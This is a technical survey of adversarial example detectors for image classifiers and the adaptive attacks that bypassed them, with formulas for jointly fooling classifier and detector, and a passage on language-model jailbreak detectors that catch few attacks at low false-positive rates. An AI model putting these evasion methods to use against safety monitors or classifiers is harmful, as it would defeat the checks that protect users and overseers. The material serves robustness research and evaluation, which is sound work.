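# Adversarial example detectors and how they were bypassed

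## What a detector does and how it is tested

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The changes to these pictures are often too small for a person to see. An adversarial example detector runs beside the classifier and labels each input natural or adversarial. If it flags an input, the system refuses to answer. The detector does not try to identify the correct class. Researchers have proposed many detectors since about 2017, and other researchers have repeatedly bypassed them.

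### Adversarial examples and their size

An input is natural if nobody made it with an attack in mind. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an image x′ that is close to a natural image x but that the classifier puts in a different class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a wrong class t that the attacker chose in advance. Untargeted attacks are easier because more outcomes count as success, and *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) puts the difference at about an order of magnitude. Attack papers therefore often report targeted attacks, since a defense that fails against them will also fail against untargeted ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a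 False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives another reason to do so when there are a thousand classes, which is that an untargeted attack may not mean much if it only changes a German shepherd into a Doberman.

Researchers nearly always measure how close x′ is to x by taking a norm of the perturbation, x′ − x. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 has L-infinity size 0.1 and L2 size 2.8, while turning one black pixel white has size 1 under both. A common L-infinity limit for small colour images is 0.031, or 8 brightness levels out of 256. Neither norm matches human perception exactly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues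 (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as well defined and argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

Three image collections recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, 32 by 32 pixels each.
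- ImageNet holds much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

A classifier's last layer computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts these logits, written Z, into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

### From correct classification to refusal

The first defenses tried to make the classifier give the right answer on adversarial inputs. Defensive distillation was among the most promising. It trains one network, then trains a second network of the same shape on the first one's output probabilities. During training it divides the logits by a constant, 100 in the strongest version, before the softmax, but it skips this division when the network is in use. Distillation reduced the success rate of the attacks of the time from 95% to 0.5%.

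Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, traced the effect to numerical rounding. Without the division, the absolute values of the second network's logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. With logits this large, softmax gave probabilities so near 0 and 1 that the gradient rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is the vector that shows how each pixel should change to raise or lower a score, so attacks that followed it had no direction in which to change the image. Adversarial examples still existed, and an attack that used the logits instead found one for every image tested.

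Adversarial training resisted attacks better. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers at the time reached about 95% on natural images.

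Because classifying adversarial examples correctly is so hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. A detector does not need to know an input's true class, and the defender can often attach it to an existing classifier without retraining. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection schemes from seven papers, all about a year old or less at the time.

The set-up is much the same today. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that returns the classifier's answer if the detector outputs 0 and refuses if it outputs 1. A refusal triggers a fallback, such as human review for uploaded images, a second identity check for face recognition, or a safe stop for a car. The paper adds that detectors without a proof behind them remain open to adaptive attacks, which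 are designed against the specific defense, including its detector.

### Two standard attacks

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the target class t. Stated directly, the task is to minimize the distance between x and x′ on condition that the classifier outputs t. Gradient descent, which takes many small downhill steps, copes badly with such a condition. Carlini and Wagner therefore turn the condition into a penalty and minimize

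‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( highest Z(x′)ᵢ among classes i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ ).

The first term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation. The loss ℓ is a logit margin, the best rival's logit minus the target's. If the target class has logit 3 and its strongest rival has 5, the margin is 2, and descent changes the pixels so as to bring it down. The confidence parameter κ (kappa) sets the point at which ℓ stops falling. At κ = 0 that happens once the target draws level, which yields a low-confidence adversarial example, only just over the line. At κ = 20 the loss keeps falling until the target leads by 20. In outline the attack runs as follows:

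1. Choose t and κ, and take a trial value of c.
2. Write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is, and run gradient descent on w. Every image along the way is then a valid one.
3. Check the class of the result. If it is t, try a smaller c. If not, try a larger one.
4. Repeat this binary search, keep the closest success, and round its pixels to whole brightness levels.

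When comparing versions of the attack, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of the search for c, with 10,000 descent steps in each. The constant has to be chosen this carefully because the distance term dominates and the class never changes if c is too small, while the descent moves too quickly towards t and ends up far from x if c is too large.

ℓ uses logits because of the same issue. For one loss computed from probabilities, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the natural image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search would be hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. Logits vary far less. An attacker who adds a term to fool a detector faces this problem again, and a badly scaled term can make a weak detector look strong.

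The attack never failed on undefended networks. The mean L2 size of its perturbations was 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet when target classes were chosen at random.

Projected gradient descent turns the question round. The attacker fixes a maximum size ε and looks for the most damaging image within it. Its ancestor, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step: it moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. Mądry and colleagues take many smaller steps:

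xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) ).

Here L is a loss that is high when the classifier does badly on the true class y, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. After each step, the projection Π brings the result back inside the limit. For L-infinity, it clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. A targeted version instead takes steps that reduce the loss for the target class t.

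Gradient methods can get stuck, so the attacker usually starts from a random point inside the limit and may restart many times. Mądry and colleagues restarted 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, and it may not hold for a classifier with a detector attached.

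Results for the Carlini-Wagner attack are reported as the size of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier, so a defense that helps raises the average size. Results for projected gradient descent are reported as a success rate at a given perturbation size. Athalye and colleagues use Carlini-Wagner for L2 and projected gradient descent for L-infinity, with 100 to 10,000 steps, and consider the choice of optimizer much less important than taking many steps. A detector complicates both attacks because x′ must fool the classifier and also score as natural.

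### Transfer

An adversarial example made on one model often fools another, even when the two have different designs and training data. This property, called transfer, lets an attacker target a model they can't inspect. The attacker trains a surrogate, a stand-in model for the same task, attacks it with full access to its parameters, and submits the resulting images to the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer within and between machine-learning techniques and used it against commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

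Adversarial examples transfer to other models more often when the attacked model misclassifies them with higher confidence. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data, attacked one, and tested the resulting examples on the other. Transfer success rose steadily as they raised κ, the attack's confidence parameter, from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Reaching that rate against a distilled network took κ = 40. Raising κ also makes the perturbation larger.

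Targeted attacks transfer between models less well than untargeted ones. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a 2017 experiment on large models in which untargeted examples that transferred were easy to find, while targeted ones rarely kept their target class on the second model. The survey also notes that the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks disappears when a model has only two classes. A detector has only two classes, so any mistake it makes on an adversarial input is the one the attacker wants.

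### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner tested each of ten detectors against three attackers, a scheme they took from earlier work on evasion. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the classifier alone. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and training method, but not its parameters or the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything, including the detector's trained parameters, and searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

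Testing should start with a strong zero-knowledge attack. If its images evade the detector, the detector has failed, since anyone who knows more could submit the same images. If the detector catches them, the tester runs the perfect-knowledge attack next. If that also fails, an attacker with less information should fail too. The limited-knowledge attack is worth running only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds, because it is then unclear whether keeping the detector's parameters secret gives any protection. To find out, the tester trains a substitute detector on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks it, and checks whether the resulting images also evade the original detector.

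Passing the first test proves very little. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues call resistance to a zero-knowledge attacker a bare minimum. They report that Carlini and Wagner regret not making this explicit in the 2017 paper, which included that attacker only to show how weak some detectors were. The guide starts from Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with keys, provided that it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input meets these conditions, but the detector's design does not.

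A failed perfect-knowledge attack is also hard to interpret, because the attack itself may have been poor. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, wrong or random. With repaired attacks they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. They list symptoms of an attack that has failed for this reason:

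- a single-step attack beats a many-step one;
- an attack without access to the model beats one with full access;
- random guessing within the size limit finds adversarial examples that gradient descent missed;
- a larger size limit brings no more successes, or success stays below 100% with no limit at all.

Breaking a defense takes one working attack. Showing that it holds means ruling out all of them, which experiments alone cannot do.

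### Measuring a detector

Most detectors compute a score for each input, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and flag inputs that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of natural inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To hold the false positive rate to 1%, the defender scores a set of natural inputs and sets the threshold so that 1% of the scores exceed it.

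The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random natural one.

An attack must both fool the classifier and escape the detector, so Bryniarski and colleagues use SR@N, the share of attacks that do both when the detector's false positive rate is N percent. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that every image fooled the classifier and the detector caught 6% of them, or that the detector caught none and 6% failed to fool the classifier. They report SR@5 because many earlier papers set the rate at 5%, and SR@50 as an extreme case in which the detector rejects half of natural inputs. A classifier without a detector is usually scored by robust accuracy, the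 share of inputs it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation of a stated size. That definition needs adjusting when the model can refuse to classify an input.

A detector can have high accuracy and a high AUC and still be useless. Suppose two hypothetical detectors are tested on 1,000 natural images and 1,000 adversarial images that all fool the classifier. Detector A gives every adversarial image a score between 0.6 and 0.8. It scores 950 of the natural images below 0.5, but the other 50, perhaps blurred or oddly lit photographs, score above 0.9. With a threshold of 0.55, it catches every attack and wrongly flags 50 natural images, so it is right on 1,950 of 2,000. At a 1% false positive rate, it may flag only 10 natural images, so the threshold must rise above 0.9 and it catches no attacks. Detector B scores 200 adversarial images higher than any natural image and cannot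 tell the other 800 from natural ones, so it still catches at least 200 attacks at that rate.

| | Best accuracy | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives | SR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 97.5% | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| Detector B | 60% | 0.60 | about 21% | about 79% |

At that setting B stops a fifth of the attacks and A stops none. Carlini and Wagner made the same point about accuracy in 2017, and asked authors to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) criticizes AUC because it averages over all false positive rates, and more than half of the total can come from rates above 50%, at which nobody would run the test. The paper studies tests that guess whether a given record was in a model's training data. One such test had 60% accuracy but found none of the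 training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Detector A is an extreme, invented case, but real detectors come close to it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce what it would otherwise refuse. The detectors read a model's internal signals, and the team ran them on four language models against twelve families of published attacks. One detector had a mean AUC of 0.962 but caught only 17.4% of attacks when limited to a 1% false positive rate. The best of the sixteen combinations of detector and model caught 41.6%. For one family of attacks, a detector with an AUC of 0.918 caught 0.2% even when allowed a 5% false positive rate. On another model, the same detector caught 11% of that family at a 5.4% false positive rate and 100% at 7.6%, a jump similar to Detector A's at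 5%. None of these attackers was trying to evade the detector.

A threshold that works on test data can also flag too many inputs in real use. Tehabsim and colleagues set one to give 5% false positives on a curated set of harmless prompts, but the detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model.

Recent papers on adversarial examples increasingly report a detector's true positive rate together with its false positive rate. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which presents a detector that examines a network's internal execution, reports the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, as well as AUC. On an ImageNet classifier, Zhang and colleagues' detector caught all the attacks with a 3.6% false positive rate, while the strongest earlier detector they tested caught 89.5% with an 11.2% false positive rate. Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high where attacks are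 rare, because false alarms can far outnumber detected attacks.

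## Detectors trained on examples of attacks

The most direct way to build a detector is to generate adversarial examples and train a neural network to tell them from natural images. Three of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2017 work this way.

Carlini and Wagner's study covered the first papers on detection. Three of the other seven detectors used principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along the directions in which they vary most. Two used other statistical tests, and two blurred the input or added randomness to the network. Some of the papers had tested their detectors against the fast gradient sign method or the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner considered both attacks too weak. They rebuilt the detectors, mostly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and bypassed all ten with targeted versions of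 their own L2 attack.

### An extra class or a second network

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples follow a different statistical distribution from the training data. If so, a classifier can learn them as one more category. They give a digit classifier an eleventh class, meaning "adversarial", and train it as follows:

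1. Train an ordinary classifier on the natural images.
2. Attack it to make an adversarial version of each training image.
3. Label all of these versions with the new class.
4. Train a new classifier on both sets, with two natural images for every adversarial one.

On MNIST, the new classifier put 84% of JSMA images in the extra class, along with more than 99.7% of fast gradient sign images with perturbations of size 0.2 or above. It also wrongly put about 0.5% of natural images there, and accuracy on natural images fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

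Which attacks the extra class catches depends heavily on the attack used in training. A classifier trained on JSMA images caught 97% of fast gradient sign images with medium-sized perturbations, but one trained on fast gradient sign images caught fewer than 10% of JSMA images and misclassified the rest. On Android malware, where the attacker edits an app's features instead of pixels, JSMA still worked, although the attacker had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that optimization-based attacks defeat their method, and add that these attacks take more computation.

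Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network to label images as natural or adversarial. They report accuracy above 99% and conclude that an attacker would find it difficult to get adversarial images past the detector.

Carlini and Wagner retrained both detectors on images from their own attack. On MNIST, Grosse's detector then caught 98.5% of new adversarial images and Gong's caught 98%, when the attacker didn't try to evade detection. Training on untargeted examples was enough to catch targeted ones. On CIFAR-10, where neither paper had claimed success, the detectors caught 70% of the attacks but also flagged 40% of natural images.

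The Carlini-Wagner attack works on Grosse's classifier without modification. The attacker chooses one of the ten digits as the target, and any image classified as that digit is not classified in the eleventh class. The attack succeeded on every image, with a mean perturbation of 2.26, which is 10% more than the 2.05 on an unprotected classifier.

### Turning two networks into one

Gong's design takes more work to attack because the image has to get past two separate networks. Carlini and Wagner solved this by combining the two into a single function G that acts like Grosse's eleven-class network. Let Z_F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logit for class i, out of N classes. Let Z_D(x) be the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags x and negative when it accepts x. Then

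G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N, and

G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ.

The first N outputs are the classifier's own logits. The last is the highest of those logits, multiplied by a number above 1 if the detector flags the image and below 1 if it accepts. G therefore outputs the extra class when the detector flags the image and the classifier's usual answer when it doesn't. This works only if the highest logit is positive. If it were negative, multiplying it by a number above 1 would lower it, and G would accept an image that the detector flags. An attacker can prevent that by adding a constant to every logit, which leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged.

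Suppose there are three classes, the image belongs to class 2, and the attacker wants class 1. The attack minimizes the usual logit margin, using values from G.

| Stage | Classifier's logits | Detector's logit | G's extra output | G's answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 2, 5, 1 | −1 | 0 × 5 = 0 | class 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Partway | 6, 4, 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 6 = 9 | adversarial | 9 − 6 = 3 |
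| End | 6, 4, 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | class 1 | 5.4 − 6 = −0.6 |

At the start, class 2 has the highest output other than class 1, so gradient descent changes the pixels to raise class 1 above it. Partway through, the classifier already outputs class 1, but the detector flags the image, and the extra output is now the highest other than class 1. The margin is now the detector's logit times 6, so gradient descent has to lower that logit. Once the margin is below zero, class 1 scores higher than both the true class and the extra class, so the classifier gives the wrong answer and the detector accepts the image.

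G could be built from probabilities by the same logic, but gradient descent would handle it badly. The detector's probability is the sigmoid of its logit, 1/(1 + e^−Z_D). At a logit of 12, where the detector gives a probability of almost 1 that the image is adversarial, that probability changes by only about 0.000006 per unit of logit. At a logit of 0 it changes by 0.25 per unit, about 40,000 times as fast. No single value of the attack's constant c suits both cases, which is also why the original attack uses logits. Carlini and Wagner ran into this problem with another detector, which scored images by how much a randomized network's probabilities varied. When they built G from that score, the detector still caught 60% of their adversarial images.

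The attack on G succeeded against Gong's detector for every MNIST image, with a mean perturbation of 2.31, about 13% more than without the detector. On CIFAR-10, the two designs raised the mean perturbation by less than 5%.

Both designs could be bypassed even when their parameters were secret. Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred between two of Grosse's classifiers, trained on separate halves of the data, 98% of the time, with a mean perturbation of 5.3. It transferred between two unprotected classifiers equally often, with a mean of 5.1. An attacker without access to the model needs more than twice the perturbation of one with access, but nearly all of the increase comes from not having the classifier's parameters, and the detector adds only 4%. Gong's detector gave the same result.

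### A detector on the inner layers

Adversarial perturbations are tiny in the image but may stand out more inside the classifier. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) therefore attach a small detector network to one of the classifier's inner layers. They train the classifier and freeze it, then attack it to make one adversarial example for each training image. Finally, they train the detector on the inner-layer values that the original and adversarial images produce.

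They measured accuracy on an equal mix of natural and adversarial images, so guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored above 80% against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% against those that pushed it below 10%. For most attacks, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer. Detectors trained on a many-step attack also worked against the one-step fast gradient sign method, but not the other way round. Detectors trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones.

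Metzen and colleagues also attacked their own detector. Their "dynamic adversary" has access to both networks and takes steps of the form

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls) + σ · sign(∇J_det) ] ).

J_cls is the classifier's loss on the true class, and J_det is the detector's loss on the correct verdict, "adversarial". Raising both makes both networks wrong on the same input, and σ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two losses. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient, so a difference in scale between the losses cannot let one dominate the other. With changes of at most one brightness level per pixel and σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than guessing while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%.

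They then trained a new detector against this attack. For every batch, they made new adversarial examples using the current detector and a random σ. The trained detector scored above 70% for every value of σ, but it was tested on the same attack it was trained on.

Carlini and Wagner tested the ordinary version, trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples, and found it difficult to train and very sensitive to the settings. It caught 99% of fast gradient sign and JSMA images. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, their best version had a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 28%, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade it. The attack on G then evaded it completely. This raised the mean perturbation by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the images were still indistinguishable from the originals. In the transfer test, the attacker had access to the classifier and one of two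 detectors. On MNIST, 84% of low-confidence adversarial examples also evaded the other detector. High-confidence examples evaded it 98% of the time, with perturbations 28% larger.

### Training against the adaptive attack

One way to defend a detector against attacks aimed at it is to train it on such attacks, as with Metzen's hardened detector. *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) trains one detector per class this way. If the classifier answers "cat", the cat detector checks whether the input is a natural image of a cat or an image of something else altered to pass as one.

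The detector h_k for class k should output 1 for natural members of the class and 0 for everything else. With L as its loss, training minimizes the sum of two averages:

- over images x outside class k, the highest value of L(h_k(x + δ), 0) for any perturbation δ of size at most ε;
- over images x in class k, L(h_k(x), 1).

The training is asymmetrical because it perturbs only images from outside the class. It also ignores the classifier, so the simulated attacker only has to fool the detector, whereas a real attacker must also make the classifier output k. This extra constraint cannot increase the detector's worst-case loss, so low loss against the simulated attacker implies low loss against the real one. Yin and colleagues call this a performance guarantee, but it depends on finding the worst δ, and the search method they use, projected gradient descent, can miss it.

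They built two systems from these detectors. The integrated system uses an ordinary classifier, then uses the detector for the predicted class to decide whether to accept the answer. The generative system has no separate classifier. It treats the detectors' scores as logits, picks the class with the highest score, and rejects the input if that score is too low.

To attack the integrated system, Yin and colleagues first tried G. Gradient descent got stuck: the highest wrong-class logit kept switching between positive and negative while the detectors continued to reject the image. When that logit is zero, G's extra output no longer depends on the detector. They switched to a two-stage loss that first fools the classifier and then raises the highest score among the detectors for the other classes. With thresholds that accepted 95% of natural images, they reported that evasion needed a mean L2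 perturbation of 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.68 and 1.1 for the best detector in the 2017 study.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, included this work among thirteen defenses they attacked, and at first expected it to withstand their attacks. They found the weakness in the second stage of the loss. Suppose the classifier now labels a cat picture as a dog, the dog detector's score is −4 and the truck detector's is −1. The loss rewards raising the truck score because it is the highest, but the system accepts or rejects the image based only on the dog score. The attack can therefore use its whole perturbation to raise the truck score and still fail. The loss used against the generative system had a similar flaw, because raising every detector's score by the same amount improves the loss without changing the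 predicted class.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the single untargeted attack with nine targeted ones, one for each wrong class:

1. Raise the classifier's logit for the target class until it leads all the others by a small margin.
2. Then raise the score of that class's detector, returning to step 1 if the classifier loses the target.
3. Do this for 100 steps per target, and keep the best result.

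They used CIFAR-10, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. Because the systems can reject inputs, Yin and colleagues count any rejected adversarial input as a success when measuring robust accuracy. The new attack cut the integrated system's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, and the generative system's from 55% to 37%, which is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves. Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered these figures by only one more percentage point, so Tramèr and colleagues think the figures are close to the true values.

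The detectors kept some robustness, unlike Gong's. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the training is incomplete because it lowers the wrong classes' scores on a perturbed image but does nothing to keep the true class's score high. They propose training all the detectors on perturbed versions of every image.

### Training the classifier to be unsure

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) uses the classifier as its own detector. Training teaches the network to have low confidence on adversarial examples, and the system rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold.

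Ordinary adversarial training demands a confident, correct answer everywhere within the limit ε. Stutz and colleagues argue that this confidence doesn't extend sensibly past the limit, which is why attackers often find adversarial examples just beyond it. Their method instead asks for less confidence as the perturbation grows. For K classes, the target is a mixture that gives weight λ to the true class and spreads 1 − λ evenly over all K, where

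λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ.

With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target probability for the true class is 100% for a natural image, 41% when the perturbation is a tenth of the limit, and barely more than 10% when it is half the limit. At the limit, the target is exactly 10% for every class. The training is meant to keep the network unsure beyond the limit too, including on kinds of perturbation not used in training.

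The attack used in training also has to change. Standard adversarial training looks for the perturbation that most reduces confidence in the true class, but the defense would refuse an image that only made the network unsure. Stutz and colleagues instead search for the perturbation that produces the highest probability for any one wrong class. The loss they maximize meets the standard Tramèr and colleagues set out a year later, that a higher loss should always bring the attack closer to success.

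A small example in the paper shows why the method may reduce accuracy less than adversarial training does. Two natural inputs lie exactly ε apart and belong to different classes. Adversarial training requires each input's label to hold all the way to the other input, which is impossible, so the best it can do is misclassify the rarer one. A network that is allowed to have low confidence on perturbed inputs can classify both correctly.

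In testing, they set the threshold to refuse at most 1% of correctly classified natural images. They ran seven attacks for each norm, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result for each image. Although trained only on L-infinity attacks, the network resisted larger L-infinity attacks and attacks measured by other norms better than a network with standard adversarial training, and it was more accurate on natural images. These results may overstate its robustness, because its confidence is nearly flat around the limit on perturbation size, where gradients give an attacker little direction. However, the tests included attacks that use only the network's outputs and so don't need its gradients.

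### Trained detectors in 2026

The papers that introduce recent trained detectors also test them against adaptive attacks, but these attacks vary in strength. Detectors like Metzen's stop working when the defender replaces the classifier, because the new network has different inner-layer values. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this problem. It condenses the values from four stages of the classifier into four vectors, and a small network scores the pattern of similarities among them. When the classifier changes, the defender keeps this scoring network and trains only a small adapter, which corrects the new vectors using the old classifier's vectors as a reference. Both classifiers must therefore run on every input.

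The training examples come from projected gradient descent against the classifier alone. The test attacks also target the detector by maximizing the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss on the answer "natural", with equal weights. Across three image datasets and three changes of classifier, the adapted detector had a mean AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for one trained from scratch on the new classifier. Reusing the old detector without adaptation gave 0.299, worse than guessing. With only 1% of the training data for the new classifier, training from scratch worked better. At a fixed threshold, the adapted detector's accuracy was 70.8%.

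The results for individual attacks suggest that these figures are too favourable. The mean AUC was 0.836 against the single-step attack, 0.874 against 20 steps of projected gradient descent, and 0.912 against a 100-step attack with adjustable step sizes. More optimization made the attacks easier to detect, which resembles one of Athalye and colleagues' symptoms of a failed attack. The equal weighting is a likely reason. The classifier's loss can keep rising long after the answer is wrong, so the extra steps may raise that loss further instead of helping the attack evade the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far themselves call for tests with stronger adaptive attacks.

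Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, put adaptive attacks into the training as well. They copy the classifier and train the copy, called the verifier, while leaving the original fixed. The system accepts the classifier's answer only if the verifier gives that class enough probability. Each training example is an image perturbed to do three things at once:

- make the classifier choose a wrong target class;
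- reduce the verifier's confidence in the true class;
- produce inner-layer values that resemble the target class's "signature", a set of up to 256 values that best separate its genuine members from attacks aimed at it.

The verifier learns to give these images their original label, so it is in effect an adversarially trained classifier that checks another classifier's answers.

The tests measured how many of the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier were also accepted by the verifier, at a false positive rate of about 5%. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the verifier accepted 57% under three attacks aimed directly at it. Four simpler detectors accepted between 98% and 100%, each under an attack on its own score. The verifier's advantage over a robust classifier is less clear. Yin and colleagues had measured an error rate of 53% at the same limit for Mądry and colleagues'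 adversarially trained classifier, which had no detector and faced untargeted attacks, which are easier to carry out.

Under a Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, the verifier accepted 96% of the adversarial examples. Part of the increase may come from the larger perturbation limit, since the L-infinity limit allows an L2 size of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. The verifier had also been trained only on L-infinity attacks.

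Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed parts of the training to see which mattered. In this comparison, the full verifier accepted 53.8% of attacks, while one without adaptive training accepted 99.8%. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images but made detection worse. Over three training runs, leaving them out raised the AUC under projected gradient descent from 0.79 to 0.83 and reduced the share of accepted attacks from 57% to 51%.

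## Density, uncertainty and other statistical tests

A designer can choose in advance a property to measure, instead of training a network to find whatever separates adversarial images from natural ones. The usual reasoning is that natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold, and that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off it. Measuring an image's distance from the manifold could then catch attacks the designer had never seen. This reasoning fails if the property comes from a particular attack or dataset rather than from the misclassification itself, because an attacker can then remove the property and still fool the classifier.

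### Principal components

In principal component analysis, the first component is the direction in which a set of images varies most, and the last components are directions in which the images hardly vary. Every image has one coefficient per component. Whitening divides each coefficient by its standard deviation across the training set, so all the coefficients of a natural image have roughly the same size.

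Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that the last whitened coefficients vary more in adversarial images than in natural ones. Their detector scores an image by the variance of these coefficients, starting from the 700th of 784 on MNIST and the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10. Its AUC against the fast gradient sign method was 1 on both datasets. Against a many-step attack, its AUC was 1 on MNIST and 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade the detector, using a penalty that kept the score within one standard deviation of the natural average. This attack produced no adversarial digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images.

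In one of their figures, every fast gradient sign digit had a score more than ten billion standard deviations from the natural average, which suggested a problem. Carlini and Wagner traced these scores to the border pixels. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the grid, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and the last principal components consist mainly of those pixels. The last 74 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. Whitening therefore divides by nearly zero, and even the faintest grey at the border produces an enormous score, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border was still black. On CIFAR-10, where the border pixels vary like any others, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural images and those from their own attack.

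Discarding the late components should stop attacks that depend on them. In 2017, Bhagoji and colleagues proposed doing this by training a classifier on only the first K components. Carlini and Wagner built 26 such classifiers for MNIST, with K from 9 to 784. The hardest to fool used 25 components and required nearly three times the perturbation of the one that used all 784. However, these were simple fully connected networks, and an undefended convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in the image, was more accurate and harder to fool than the best of them. Carlini and Wagner then gave a convolutional network images rebuilt from their first components, and it was no more robust. An attack on a system that discards the late components changes only the early ones, so its images also get past Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector.

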